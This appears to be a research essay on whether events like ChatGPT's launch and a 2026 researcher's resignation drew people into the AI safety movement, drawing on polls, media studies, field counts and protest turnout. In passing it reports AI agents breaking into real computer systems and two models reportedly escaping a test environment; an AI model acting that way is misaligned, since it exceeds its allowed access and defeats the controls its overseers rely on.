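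The 7 percent figure also can't show how ChatGPT's release affected opinion, because the first survey came shortly afterwards. The figure may include people whom ChatGPT had alarmed, or it may have been about the same for years. Older polls asked different questions. In a 2018 Brookings Institution poll listed by AI Impacts, a research project that collects surveys about AI, 32 percent called AI a threat to humans and 24 percent said it was no threat. But that question named AI, which makes worry much easier to express.

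The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They probably spend more time online than most Americans, and because they aren't a random sample, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The Observatory calls the method rough, notes that some people don't take every question seriously, and doesn't consider the 34 percent very meaningful on its own. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, provided that similar people have answered each time.

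Awareness grew fastest in the four months after ChatGPT's release and in the first eight months of 2026. The Observatory guesses that the second rise came from faster progress in AI and from what it calls the "rogue AI summer", when the first of the year's incidents became public. If so, incidents and capabilities together raised awareness about as quickly in 2026 as ChatGPT's release had. But the estimate for ChatGPT is based on two small surveys four months apart and could easily be wrong by half.

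### More news, and more of it about danger

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The articles were published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The average number per month rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it.

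Software then labelled the sentences about AI by the kind of situation they described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Because there were also far more articles overall, the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 380. A regular reader would have seen far more stories linking AI with danger, even though the typical story had changed only moderately.

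Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase concerned specific misuses such as fraud, but sentences about a vague or unspecified threat from AI also roughly doubled.

Language about warning grew the most, to as much as three times its earlier share. The second period ran until the end of May 2023, and by then the Future of Life Institute had published its call for a pause and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks. Many of the warnings in the news presumably came from people like these, so comparing two six-month blocks can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the people who used the moment to warn about AI.

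Search data from ChatGPT's first three months are useful because they end before the call for a pause. *How popular is ChatGPT* (Stewart, 2023) uses Google Trends, which gives relative search volumes but not the number of searches, so it compares AI topics with more familiar ones. Americans searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift, and their searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold. Worldwide, searches about AI had been about as common as searches about dinosaurs for most of a decade. They roughly tripled in less than a year, reaching the level of searches about birds.

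Searches about AI alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, had quadrupled over two years. They were still only about as common as searches about colonizing the moon, and Stewart, judging by eye, could see no clear effect of ChatGPT's release. People looked up the product and its maker, but few seem to have gone on to look up alignment, the problem the AI safety movement works on. We would expect this if seeing a jump in AI capability doesn't teach people the argument about losing control. Stewart's data end on 23 February 2023, so they can't show whether searches for alignment rose sharply once newspapers covered that argument.

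### A darker debate with different people in it

On Twitter, the debate about ChatGPT became more critical within two months of the launch. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) studied the launch as a focusing event and asked who joined the debate, when, and with what opinion. The study covers 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users posted between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. A language model rated each tweet as positive, neutral or negative toward ChatGPT and, where possible, inferred users' countries and occupations from their profiles.

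About half of the tweets about ChatGPT were neutral, and 31 percent were positive. People whose jobs require programming tended to join early, and those whose jobs require mathematics were more positive than others. People in writing jobs joined later and were less positive. In general, the later someone first tweeted about ChatGPT, the less favourable their tweets were. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the debate became more negative mainly because the people who joined later were more sceptical, not because early enthusiasts had changed their minds.

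Suppose, for example, that 1,000 programmers tweet about ChatGPT in the first week and 10 percent of them are critical. A month later, 1,000 writers join them, 30 percent of whom are critical. The share of critics among those tweeting has doubled from 10 to 20 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

Moral shock happens to individuals, so a change in public mood is not enough to show it. A debate may become more negative after a sudden event because the event shocked many people at once, but this can also happen when no one was shocked, because people with different jobs and interests notice the event at different times. To find moral shocks, researchers would have to follow the same people from before the event to after it.

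The finding doesn't rule out moral shock, however. If anger led a writer to tweet about AI for the first time, she would appear in these data as a change in who was talking, even though she had changed too. One episode that fits this description well began on 10 December 2022, when a user's tweet about publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools spread widely. Writers, editors and art directors responded with a wave of criticism about ethics and the devaluing of creative work. They had a particular person to blame and a rule they thought he had broken. This makes the book a better candidate for a moral shock than ChatGPT's launch, although their grievance was about creative work rather than human extinction.

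That the early enthusiasts kept their opinions is also less certain than it sounds, because the evidence mainly compares early joiners with late ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. *Rising Moralization in Social Media Discourse*, a study of 9.7 million Twitter posts from 2013 to 2021, attributes the growth of moral language both to individual users moralizing more over time and to changes in who was posting. An analysis that separated these two effects in tweets about existential risk would test Jasper's idea much better than the overall tone of the ChatGPT debate does.

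### Moral language without a moral panic

The best evidence that a capability jump set off a moral reaction comes from American headlines. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a psychology preprint, measured moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. By this measure, AI was about as moralized as vaccines and genetically modified food, which have had committed moral opponents for decades. Moral language about AI spiked most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version of the preprint also reports a surge after the launch of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

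The same researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6 to 44 percent, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would still object if the use proved safe and beneficial, which psychologists take as a sign of moral conviction. Up to 573 days later, the researchers gave some of these people a task in which AI would have helped. A moralization score one standard deviation higher predicted 42 percent less use of AI.

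So moral feelings about AI can last for well over a year and affect what people do. But these people acted by avoiding a product, which they could do alone and without hearing of any movement. They also differ from most people in AI safety, whose objection depends on the consequences. Someone who fears extinction should welcome advanced AI if it can be made safe, while the typical moral opponent in these surveys would not.

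Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam found a much calmer reaction in the Netherlands. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, they wanted to observe a moral panic as it developed. In sociology, a moral panic is an outburst of public concern in which people largely agree that something threatens society, become hostile to its supposed cause, and exaggerate the danger. They analysed 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same group of Dutch adults four times over those months. The first survey had 1,212 usable respondents and the last had 750.

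Only people who had heard of ChatGPT gave an opinion about it. The first scale below runs from 1 (ChatGPT will have no effect on society) to 7 (it will have a large effect). The second runs from 1 (it will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better).

| Survey, 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of effect, average | Worse or better, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
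| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

Awareness of ChatGPT spread very quickly, but opinion stayed slightly on the pessimistic side of neutral. News coverage didn't become more negative overall, and the proportion of negative sentences fell a little. People who followed more news learned of ChatGPT sooner. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54 percent of those with fairly high exposure to news about ChatGPT would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of those with fairly low exposure. The tone of that news had no detectable influence on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse.

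The American and Dutch findings are compatible. The American spike came within weeks of the launch, while the Dutch data begin in January, when some of the excitement may already have passed. The studies also measured different things. A headline asking whether it is cheating to write an essay with ChatGPT uses moral language without being hostile to ChatGPT, so it could add to the American spike and still count as neutral in the Dutch analysis. Moral language can also rise steeply without a moral panic.

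National reporting habits may also be part of the explanation. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the implied lesson of news stories from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories about AI were the most likely to carry a cautionary lesson. About 33 percent of them were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But North American stories on other subjects were even more negative, at 41 percent. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

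The sample included no Dutch newspapers, so it gives a reason to expect American and Dutch coverage to differ but does not show that they do. A constant habit of negativity also cannot explain a sudden jump in moral language. ChatGPT's launch probably provoked moral commentary in the American press. The Dutch results suggest that such commentary does not necessarily change readers' opinions much, though nobody has tested this with the same measures in both countries.

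### Asking people about a pause

Pollsters started asking about a pause in AI development within days of the open letter. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69 percent said they would, 13 percent said they would not and 18 percent were unsure. Support was close to the level of Dutch opposition to cruise missiles before the demonstration that few of those opponents attended.

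The question had mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears of "profound risks", which may have encouraged people to say yes. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people a few days later and gave each person one of three wordings at random:

| Wording | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 57% | 22% |
| With the technology leaders' fears, as before | 61% | 19% |
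| With those fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

Across different pollsters and wordings, about half or more of Americans supported a pause and a quarter or fewer opposed it. In one 2023 poll listed by AI Impacts, 49 percent supported a "legally enforced" pause and 25 percent were against it. That poll was conducted for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution.

Answers about extinction depend much more on how the question is asked. In both of YouGov's April polls, 46 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In the same month, only 12 percent of the Observatory's respondents thought of AI without prompting. The samples differed, but most of that gap must come from the prompt. In the second YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and a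 quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion. Earlier in that poll, only 43 percent had said they were concerned about human extinction in general, yet 66 percent were then concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Naming a threat evidently makes people more willing to say they worry about it.

In an early 2023 poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI causing extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. This doesn't fit the idea that people avoid thinking badly of products they enjoy. Age probably accounts for some of the difference, since 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older.

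The polls don't show how much people cared. Supporting a pause in a questionnaire takes no effort, and many respondents had probably first heard of the idea that week or in the question itself. Even with the higher awareness of December 2025, Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

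On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the announcement had more than 150 million views.

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and received far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* later reported more than 7 million views for Sharma's letter. Coxon's post had 150 million views, at least twenty times as many as either earlier post. X counts a view each time it displays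 a post, so many fewer than 150 million people saw it.

His post, like the company heads' 2023 statement on extinction, fits the definition of a moral shock better than ChatGPT does. It also openly accused the companies of wrongdoing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, made the post harder to dismiss by publicly agreeing with it and putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. It compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

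None of this was new to people who followed the subject, because Hinton had been giving odds of 10 to 20 percent for years. Lichtenberg suggests the audience had changed more than the message. Polls showed a majority of Americans turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity rates. People who already resented AI companies over their power bills may have been more willing to believe the companies were also endangering their lives.

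Another possibility is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can start almost by accident, such as when a few large accounts share a post early on. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no guide to whether Coxon was right. It also doesn't show that millions of people were shocked independently, since many will have seen the post because someone they follow shared it. Seeing it that way falls somewhere between reading a newspaper and hearing from a friend.

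Capability jumps may also have contributed to the attention. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day as Coxon's post, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. Because so many causes coincided, researchers are unlikely to work out how much attention each one produced.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was already working on legislation to pause AI development. Ordinary readers had fewer ways to act, and Forlini complained that Coxon's post left people anxious without telling them what to do. Like many opponents of the restart at Three Mile Island, some of them may not have known of any group to join, and the post did not name one. Opponents of data centres were better placed because they had local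 projects to fight. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 of them. Some people angered by Coxon's post may have found that cause easier to join than AI safety.

### Did attention fade after each peak?

Attention to ChatGPT itself rose and fell quickly. The number of tweets about it dropped in mid-December 2022 and picked up again in January, when Microsoft's interest in OpenAI became news. In the Netherlands, news coverage grew in early 2023 and then gradually declined.

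Dutch opinion seems to have followed a similar path. Dubèl and colleagues report that views of ChatGPT became slightly more positive over time. But their model predicts each person's answer from the previous one, so the first answers it predicts are from March and April, when opinion was lowest. The average fell from 3.58 in January to 3.32 in those months, then recovered. GPT-4, the open letter and Italy's block on ChatGPT all came around that low point.

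People who had only just heard of ChatGPT could account for some of the fall, as late joiners did on Twitter. But they made up a little under a quarter of those answering in the spring. If everyone else had kept the same opinion, the newcomers would have needed an average of about 2.5 on the seven-point scale to cause the whole fall, which is very low for this scale. So some individuals probably became more pessimistic that spring, though the overall change was only a quarter of a point and was gone by the autumn.

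Awareness of extinction risk, by contrast, grew slowly after April 2023 but never fell in the Observatory's surveys. People may stop reading about AI after a few weeks but still remember years later, when asked, that it is one of the things that could kill everyone. If so, each new event reaches an audience that already knows more of the argument than the previous audience did. This could be another reason Coxon's post spread so much further than Leike's.

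It is too early to say whether the attention of September 2026 lasted, because the reports by Axios, Lichtenberg and Forlini all date from the week of the post. The 34 percent figure is from August, before Coxon's resignation, so it provides the baseline that was missing for ChatGPT. Repeating the question would show whether the post taught many people something new or mostly reached those who had already heard it.

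Even a very large opinion poll would not show whether anyone joined the AI safety movement. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so 10,000 recruits, enough to transform the movement, would be one adult in 26,000. A survey of 300 people would almost certainly miss them all, and YouGov's sample of 20,810 would include fewer than one on average.

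## Counts of researchers, applicants and protesters

Records of jobs, course places, marches and petitions show what people did, so they can reveal recruitment that a poll would miss. But most of the figures come from people inside the movement, who would like it to look large, and almost none separate strangers from friends of existing members.

### Full-time workers before and after ChatGPT

Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, has twice estimated how many people work in the field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, published in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. Three years later, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. Both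 posts count full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

If a group grows from N₀ to N₁ in t years, its average yearly growth is

(N₁/N₀)^(1/t) − 1

The AI safety field grew from 400 people to 1,100 in three years, or 40 percent a year. The number of people doing technical work doubled, which is 26 percent a year, and the number doing non-technical work grew fivefold, or 71 percent a year.

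To credit ChatGPT with any of the technical growth, we need to know how fast the field would have grown without it. There are at least three ways to estimate this from McAleese's figures, and they disagree:

| Assumption about the trend | Technical workers expected in 2025 | Actual estimate (600) compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 28% a year, starting from 300 | 629 | 29 fewer |
| 21% a year, starting from 300 | 531 | 69 more |
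| The curve McAleese fitted in 2022 | 484 | 116 more |

The 28 percent is McAleese's 2022 estimate of growth up to then. Compared with that rate, the technical field grew slightly more slowly after ChatGPT. The fitted curve rises at the same rate but gives a much lower forecast because it was already too low in 2022. Its forecast of 484 implies about 230 people in 2022, when McAleese had counted nearly 300. The 21 percent comes from the 2025 data, which include the years after ChatGPT, so it isn't a clean baseline for growth before ChatGPT either.

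ChatGPT could therefore account for between none and just over a third of the 300 additional researchers. Even that range is too narrow, because the counts are rough. McAleese looked at organizations' team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. His 2022 range for technical researchers ran from about 100 to 560. If he missed 100 people that year and the true number was 400, annual growth since then falls from 26 percent to 14 percent.

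McAleese probably did miss some researchers in his earlier graph. A reader of the 2025 post noticed that the new graph showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the old one had shown fewer than 50. McAleese explained that he had added more organizations and now assumed that each one had always had its present number of staff. The new graph therefore counts the 30 safety researchers he estimates at Google DeepMind from 2010, when the company started, which overstates the early totals. It also can rise only when an organization opens, so it couldn't show an existing team doubling in size after ChatGPT.

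The same graph is not evidence that GPT-3 sped up the field's growth. Growth looks slow until about 2020 and rapid afterwards, but McAleese found that an exponential curve fits best, and such curves always seem to take off toward the end. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage each year, so a larger field gains more people. At 21 percent, a field of 100 people gains 21 in a year and a field of 500 gains 105.

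The number of publications was also rising fast well before ChatGPT. In a comment on his 2022 post, McAleese cites research that found fewer than 20 new alignment preprints and forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. Part of that rise reflects a new website for publishing this research, the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 and whose posts increased much faster than preprints did.

In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a forum discussion from 2024, McAleese estimated that the whole field had about 580 people. He applied the earlier growth rate of 28 percent to the earlier count of 400 (400 × 1.28^1.5). Because the estimate assumes that growth continued at that rate, it isn't evidence that the field grew after ChatGPT.

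One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, a gain more than twice the size of the entire safety field. If these figures are roughly right, technical safety research shrank as a share of AI work while ChatGPT was making AI famous. Most people who were impressed enough by ChatGPT to change careers seem to have gone into building AI.

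### Policy jobs and a longer list

Non-technical work seems to give more support to the idea that ChatGPT brought people in. It grew much faster than technical work, and McAleese sees the growth speed up around 2023, when an effect of ChatGPT should appear.

Much of the 71 percent growth, however, comes from the 2025 list covering more institutions. It includes some that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, which mainly study how AI affects society today. Institutions like these account for about a quarter of the non-technical workers in 2025. If they had all employed as many people in 2022 as in 2025, the true growth rate would be about 31 percent a year, close to the 30 percent that McAleese's models give for the whole period since 2010. They probably had fewer staff in 2022, so the true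 rate lies between 31 and 71 percent. Some readers thought the original figure of 100 was too high, which would make the growth rate higher.

Governments created many of the jobs that were really new. The British AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office opened in 2023 or 2024, and McAleese lists about 85 non-technical workers at the three, plus 50 technical workers at the British institute. As a focusing event, ChatGPT probably helped bring about these offices, but that doesn't mean the people they hired had felt any shock.

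In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed "AI governance" as an interest, and in 2025 he found more than 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so the increase includes people who had long studied technology policy and adopted a newly fashionable name for it.

The exact figures are uncertain, but they are tiny compared with ChatGPT's audience, which analysts estimated at 100 million users within about two months of its launch. Even if all 700 people who joined the field by 2025 came because of ChatGPT, that would be only one recruit for every 140,000 of those early users.

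### Applications and course places

Course enrollment should respond to an event sooner than employment does, since a person can apply for a course in an evening. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in Cambridge in August 2022, runs AI Safety Fundamentals, the successor to a reading course that began there in 2021. It reported in early 2024 that more than 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. These graduates far outnumber the few hundred people working in the field, but the courses take only about five hours a week for two or three months, and many graduates keep their old jobs.

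At the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, BlueDot did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. People who enrolled then had most likely heard about the course from someone who already knew of it. That person could have been a stranger posting on social media, but this kind of recruitment is much closer to what network theories describe than to people seeking out a movement.

BlueDot's capacity also grew in 2023. It redesigned its alignment course, added one on AI governance, built new websites and automated much of the administration. By the end of the year it could start a course every month instead of every four or five months, with the same number of staff. It estimated that more than 100 local groups around the world were using its materials to run their own courses. If earlier courses had turned people away, the number of graduates would have risen even if interest in AI safety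 had stayed the same.

The mentoring programme MATS had about 31 participants in summer 2022 and about 60 a year later. These numbers too depend on how many mentors and stipends the organizers could provide, so applications are better evidence of demand. For the summer 2023 round, MATS advertised more widely than before, through a post on Twitter and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. While applications were still open that spring, its staff wrote that they had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants from these sources".

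If ChatGPT had worried many people outside the field enough that they wanted to do safety research, some of them should have applied by then. But many people apply just before a deadline, so a late rush is possible, and MATS expects research skills that a newly alarmed teacher or lawyer wouldn't have. MATS was also advertising to student AI safety groups, which its staff had noticed were growing. People drawn to AI safety by ChatGPT may have joined those groups first.

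The best evidence would be annual counts of applications, made with a consistent method and starting well before November 2022. Such counts do not seem to be readily available for BlueDot's course, MATS or AI Safety Camp. These programmes have presumably kept their application forms, many of which ask how the applicant heard of the programme, so a researcher could still compile the counts.

### The pause letter and the start of PauseAI

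Campaigning is easier to date than careers. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The first 1,000-plus signatories included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Anyone could sign online, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. A few early signatures were fake, so the institute had to start checking signatures.

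The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022, organized the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed on 30 May. The center sought signatures from scientists and other notable people, and had several hundred at the launch. The list can't show how many strangers an event alarmed, because the organizers decided whose names they wanted. The earlier letter was open to everybody, but signing it took a minute and led to nothing further unless the signatory went looking for it.

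Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, did go further. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, he put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that month. PauseAI protested at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 and outside OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024. In May 2024 it held protests in thirteen countries.

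PauseAI started almost six months after ChatGPT but only two months after GPT-4 and the letter, and its name repeats the letter's demand. This timing fits better with the idea that people needed somebody to interpret the event and give them something to ask for. On the simplest version of the moral shock account, a protest group should have appeared in the first weeks after ChatGPT, when public amazement was highest. But PauseAI is only one group, and its founder may have been worrying for months before he acted. GPT-4 and the letter also came so close together that nobody can say which mattered more.

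### Who turned up

PauseAI has chapters in many countries, but the best series of turnout figures comes from London. Most of these figures are in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) by Joseph Miller, the British chapter's director. The table also includes a San Francisco protest by a separate group, Stop the AI Race, and a wider London march that Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, helped to organize.

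| Date | Protest | People | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI's first in Britain, at Google DeepMind | 2 | ChatGPT |
| By early 2025 | PauseAI UK's largest so far | Fewer than 50 | More than two years of new models |
| February 2026 | Joint march past OpenAI's London office | About 300 | A year of full-time organizing |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Sharma's resignation from Anthropic |
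| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 | The summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | The same, and the autumn's mathematical results |

Only two people, including the organizer, attended the first British protest, which took place in the year when ChatGPT was most novel. Models improved over the next year and a half, but no London protest in that time was large enough to fill a street. Whatever their effect on the research field, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT did not quickly lead to large protests.

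Miller calls all his numbers rough approximations, because people arrive and leave at different times. PauseAI held the February 2026 march jointly with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the existing harms of AI. The two groups had about equal numbers there, so PauseAI's share was perhaps 150 people, though some came for both. Pull the Plug gave a higher total of 500.

Estimates for November differ even more. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives about 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report from Turkey's state news agency, gives only "hundreds". This disagreement matters because PauseAI UK was already growing. Miller had suggested, without wanting anyone to take the exact number seriously, that its protests were doubling in size every seven months. Starting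 from 300 in February, nine more months at that pace would give

300 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 730

or about 370 if we count only PauseAI's half of the February crowd. A turnout of 1,000 would be well above the trend, as we would expect if Coxon's warning and the incidents had brought in new people. "Hundreds" could be exactly on it. The Riemann proof can't have contributed much to either figure, since Anthropic announced it the day before the march.

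The San Francisco protest took place outside Anthropic's office, in a city full of AI researchers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd as mostly men, very earnest, nearly all white, and small enough to fit into a couple of subway cars. The speakers included Nate Soares of MIRI. This sounds like a gathering of people already in or near the movement, but a small one given how many of them live nearby. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organization, thinks protests stay small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

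If Elmore is right, the research field is a poor source of protesters, and the campaign groups must recruit elsewhere. Miller says that a large fraction of PauseAI UK's members had never been involved in grassroots advocacy. This gives some support to the moral shock account, but he gives no percentage, and first-time activists were not necessarily strangers to AI safety.

People who join a campaign about AI also may not share the AI safety movement's main concern. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an appeal PauseAI published in 2026, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks and grievances. If the same is true elsewhere, a count of PauseAI's members would overstate recruitment to the cause of preventing catastrophe by roughly a factor of two.

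### Tens of thousands in a fortnight

The sharpest rise in any of the records came in September 2026. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days, and linked the surge to news of AI agents hacking companies and to warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Miller told the newspaper that the group had grown fairly steadily for three years, but that in the previous week "it has all completely changed", with huge numbers of people joining for the first time.

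This count comes closest to what Jasper and Walsh would predict. It rose within days, far above the previous trend, and no campaign group had arranged Coxon's post. The incidents were also companies' failures, which gave people somebody to blame. But the count is a single figure in a local newspaper, presumably from PauseAI itself, and the article doesn't explain what signing up involved. Many people may only have given an email address. Earlier in 2026, Miller put the group's active base at about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event.

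On Tuesday 15 September, PauseAI protested outside Downing Street, the prime minister's office. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) presented the protest as a response to the extinction warning by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. A week was enough time to gather protesters, but someone had to call the protest. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a student who helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation. She was a PauseAI volunteer who had already handed out leaflets, run media campaigns and given public talks.

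PauseAI next marched in November, after the new supporters had had two months to become more involved. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so even if all 1,000 marchers had signed up in September, at most one in twenty of the new supporters came. The Dutch campaign against cruise missiles got about one in eighteen opponents of the missiles to a demonstration. The similarity is partly luck, since some of the marchers had belonged to PauseAI for years and many of the new supporters must live far from London. But it suggests that people who join after a shock are no more likely to march than ordinary sympathizers.

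On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, two Americans started petitions about AI on Resistbot, a service for writing to politicians. *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* cites Coxon by name and has 1,604 signatures. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, whose writer was "horrified to read today" about the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, has 645. Both petitions are examples of outrage leading to action within days, apparently without an organization behind them. Together they have only one signature for about every 67,000 views of Coxon's post.

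A petition on the UK Parliament's website gives some idea of how things stood before September. It asked the British government to act against a race to build superintelligence, and by June 2026, about three months after it opened, it had 63 signatures. It needed 10,000 for a government reply and 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate. Polls had long suggested that millions of Britons were uneasy about AI, but hardly any of them had found this petition.

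In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg. The number had reached nearly 1,400 by 10 September, according to the first Resistbot petition. The incident may well have moved these employees to act, but they already knew the subject, and a letter that circulates among colleagues is a clear case of network recruitment.

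### Organizers, money and well-known names

McCarthy and Zald would focus on the people who organized the responses rather than on the events. If organizing explains the growth, numbers should rise after a group hires staff, trains volunteers or finds allies, even in months without dramatic news. A jump soon after an event, without any extra organizing, would suggest that events explain the growth instead.

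London's figures up to February 2026 fit the organizational account well. Miller began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK around early 2025, and the chapter later gained a deputy director. Over the next year its protests grew from fewer than 50 people to about 300. Attendance, he writes, is "always strongly correlated with the work spent organising". A protest in February 2025 was unusually small, he says, because he was busy and had put little effort into it. In June 2025 PauseAI held its biggest protest up to then, outside Google DeepMind. It had just brought about 60 volunteers to London from around the world for a training conference, so many of the people in the crowd must already have been members.

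The location of protests also suggests, though less clearly, that they grow more where a movement already exists. London has consistently had larger AI protests than any other city, and it has hundreds of AI safety researchers and dozens of related organizations. This resembles Germany after Chernobyl, where protest grew most because a movement was already active. But San Francisco has at least as many people in the field, and its March protest was smaller than London's in February. A good organizer may matter more than a large local community.

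Money explains less about the protests than one might think. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* puts PauseAI's funding at about $600,000 since 2023. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI fifty times as much in a single 2017 grant. PauseAI seems to have had no full-time employee until late 2024, because *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* reported in autumn 2025 that the group's first one was leaving after a year. Volunteers therefore ran the thirteen-country protest of May 2024. In November 2026, Gates's *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* still called grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates used to run such a group and was appealing for money, but PauseAI's budget supports the claim.

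The number of research jobs depends on funding. The technical field's steady growth of 20 to 30 percent a year looks more like the result of regular hiring and grants than of a few sudden events. More money has recently gone into politics too. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described AI safety's political action committees, which raise money for election campaigns, as a major funding force by October 2026. Their spending may have affected how much voters heard about AI risk that autumn, which makes it harder to attribute the growth in November's march to Coxon alone.

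Well-known names and allied organizations can bring in thousands of people. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI told its supporters that the coming weeks might be the biggest moment for awareness of extinction risk since the pause letter, and it helped host a launch party in London. The next turnout figure for London is from five months later, so nobody can tell how many people marched because of the book.

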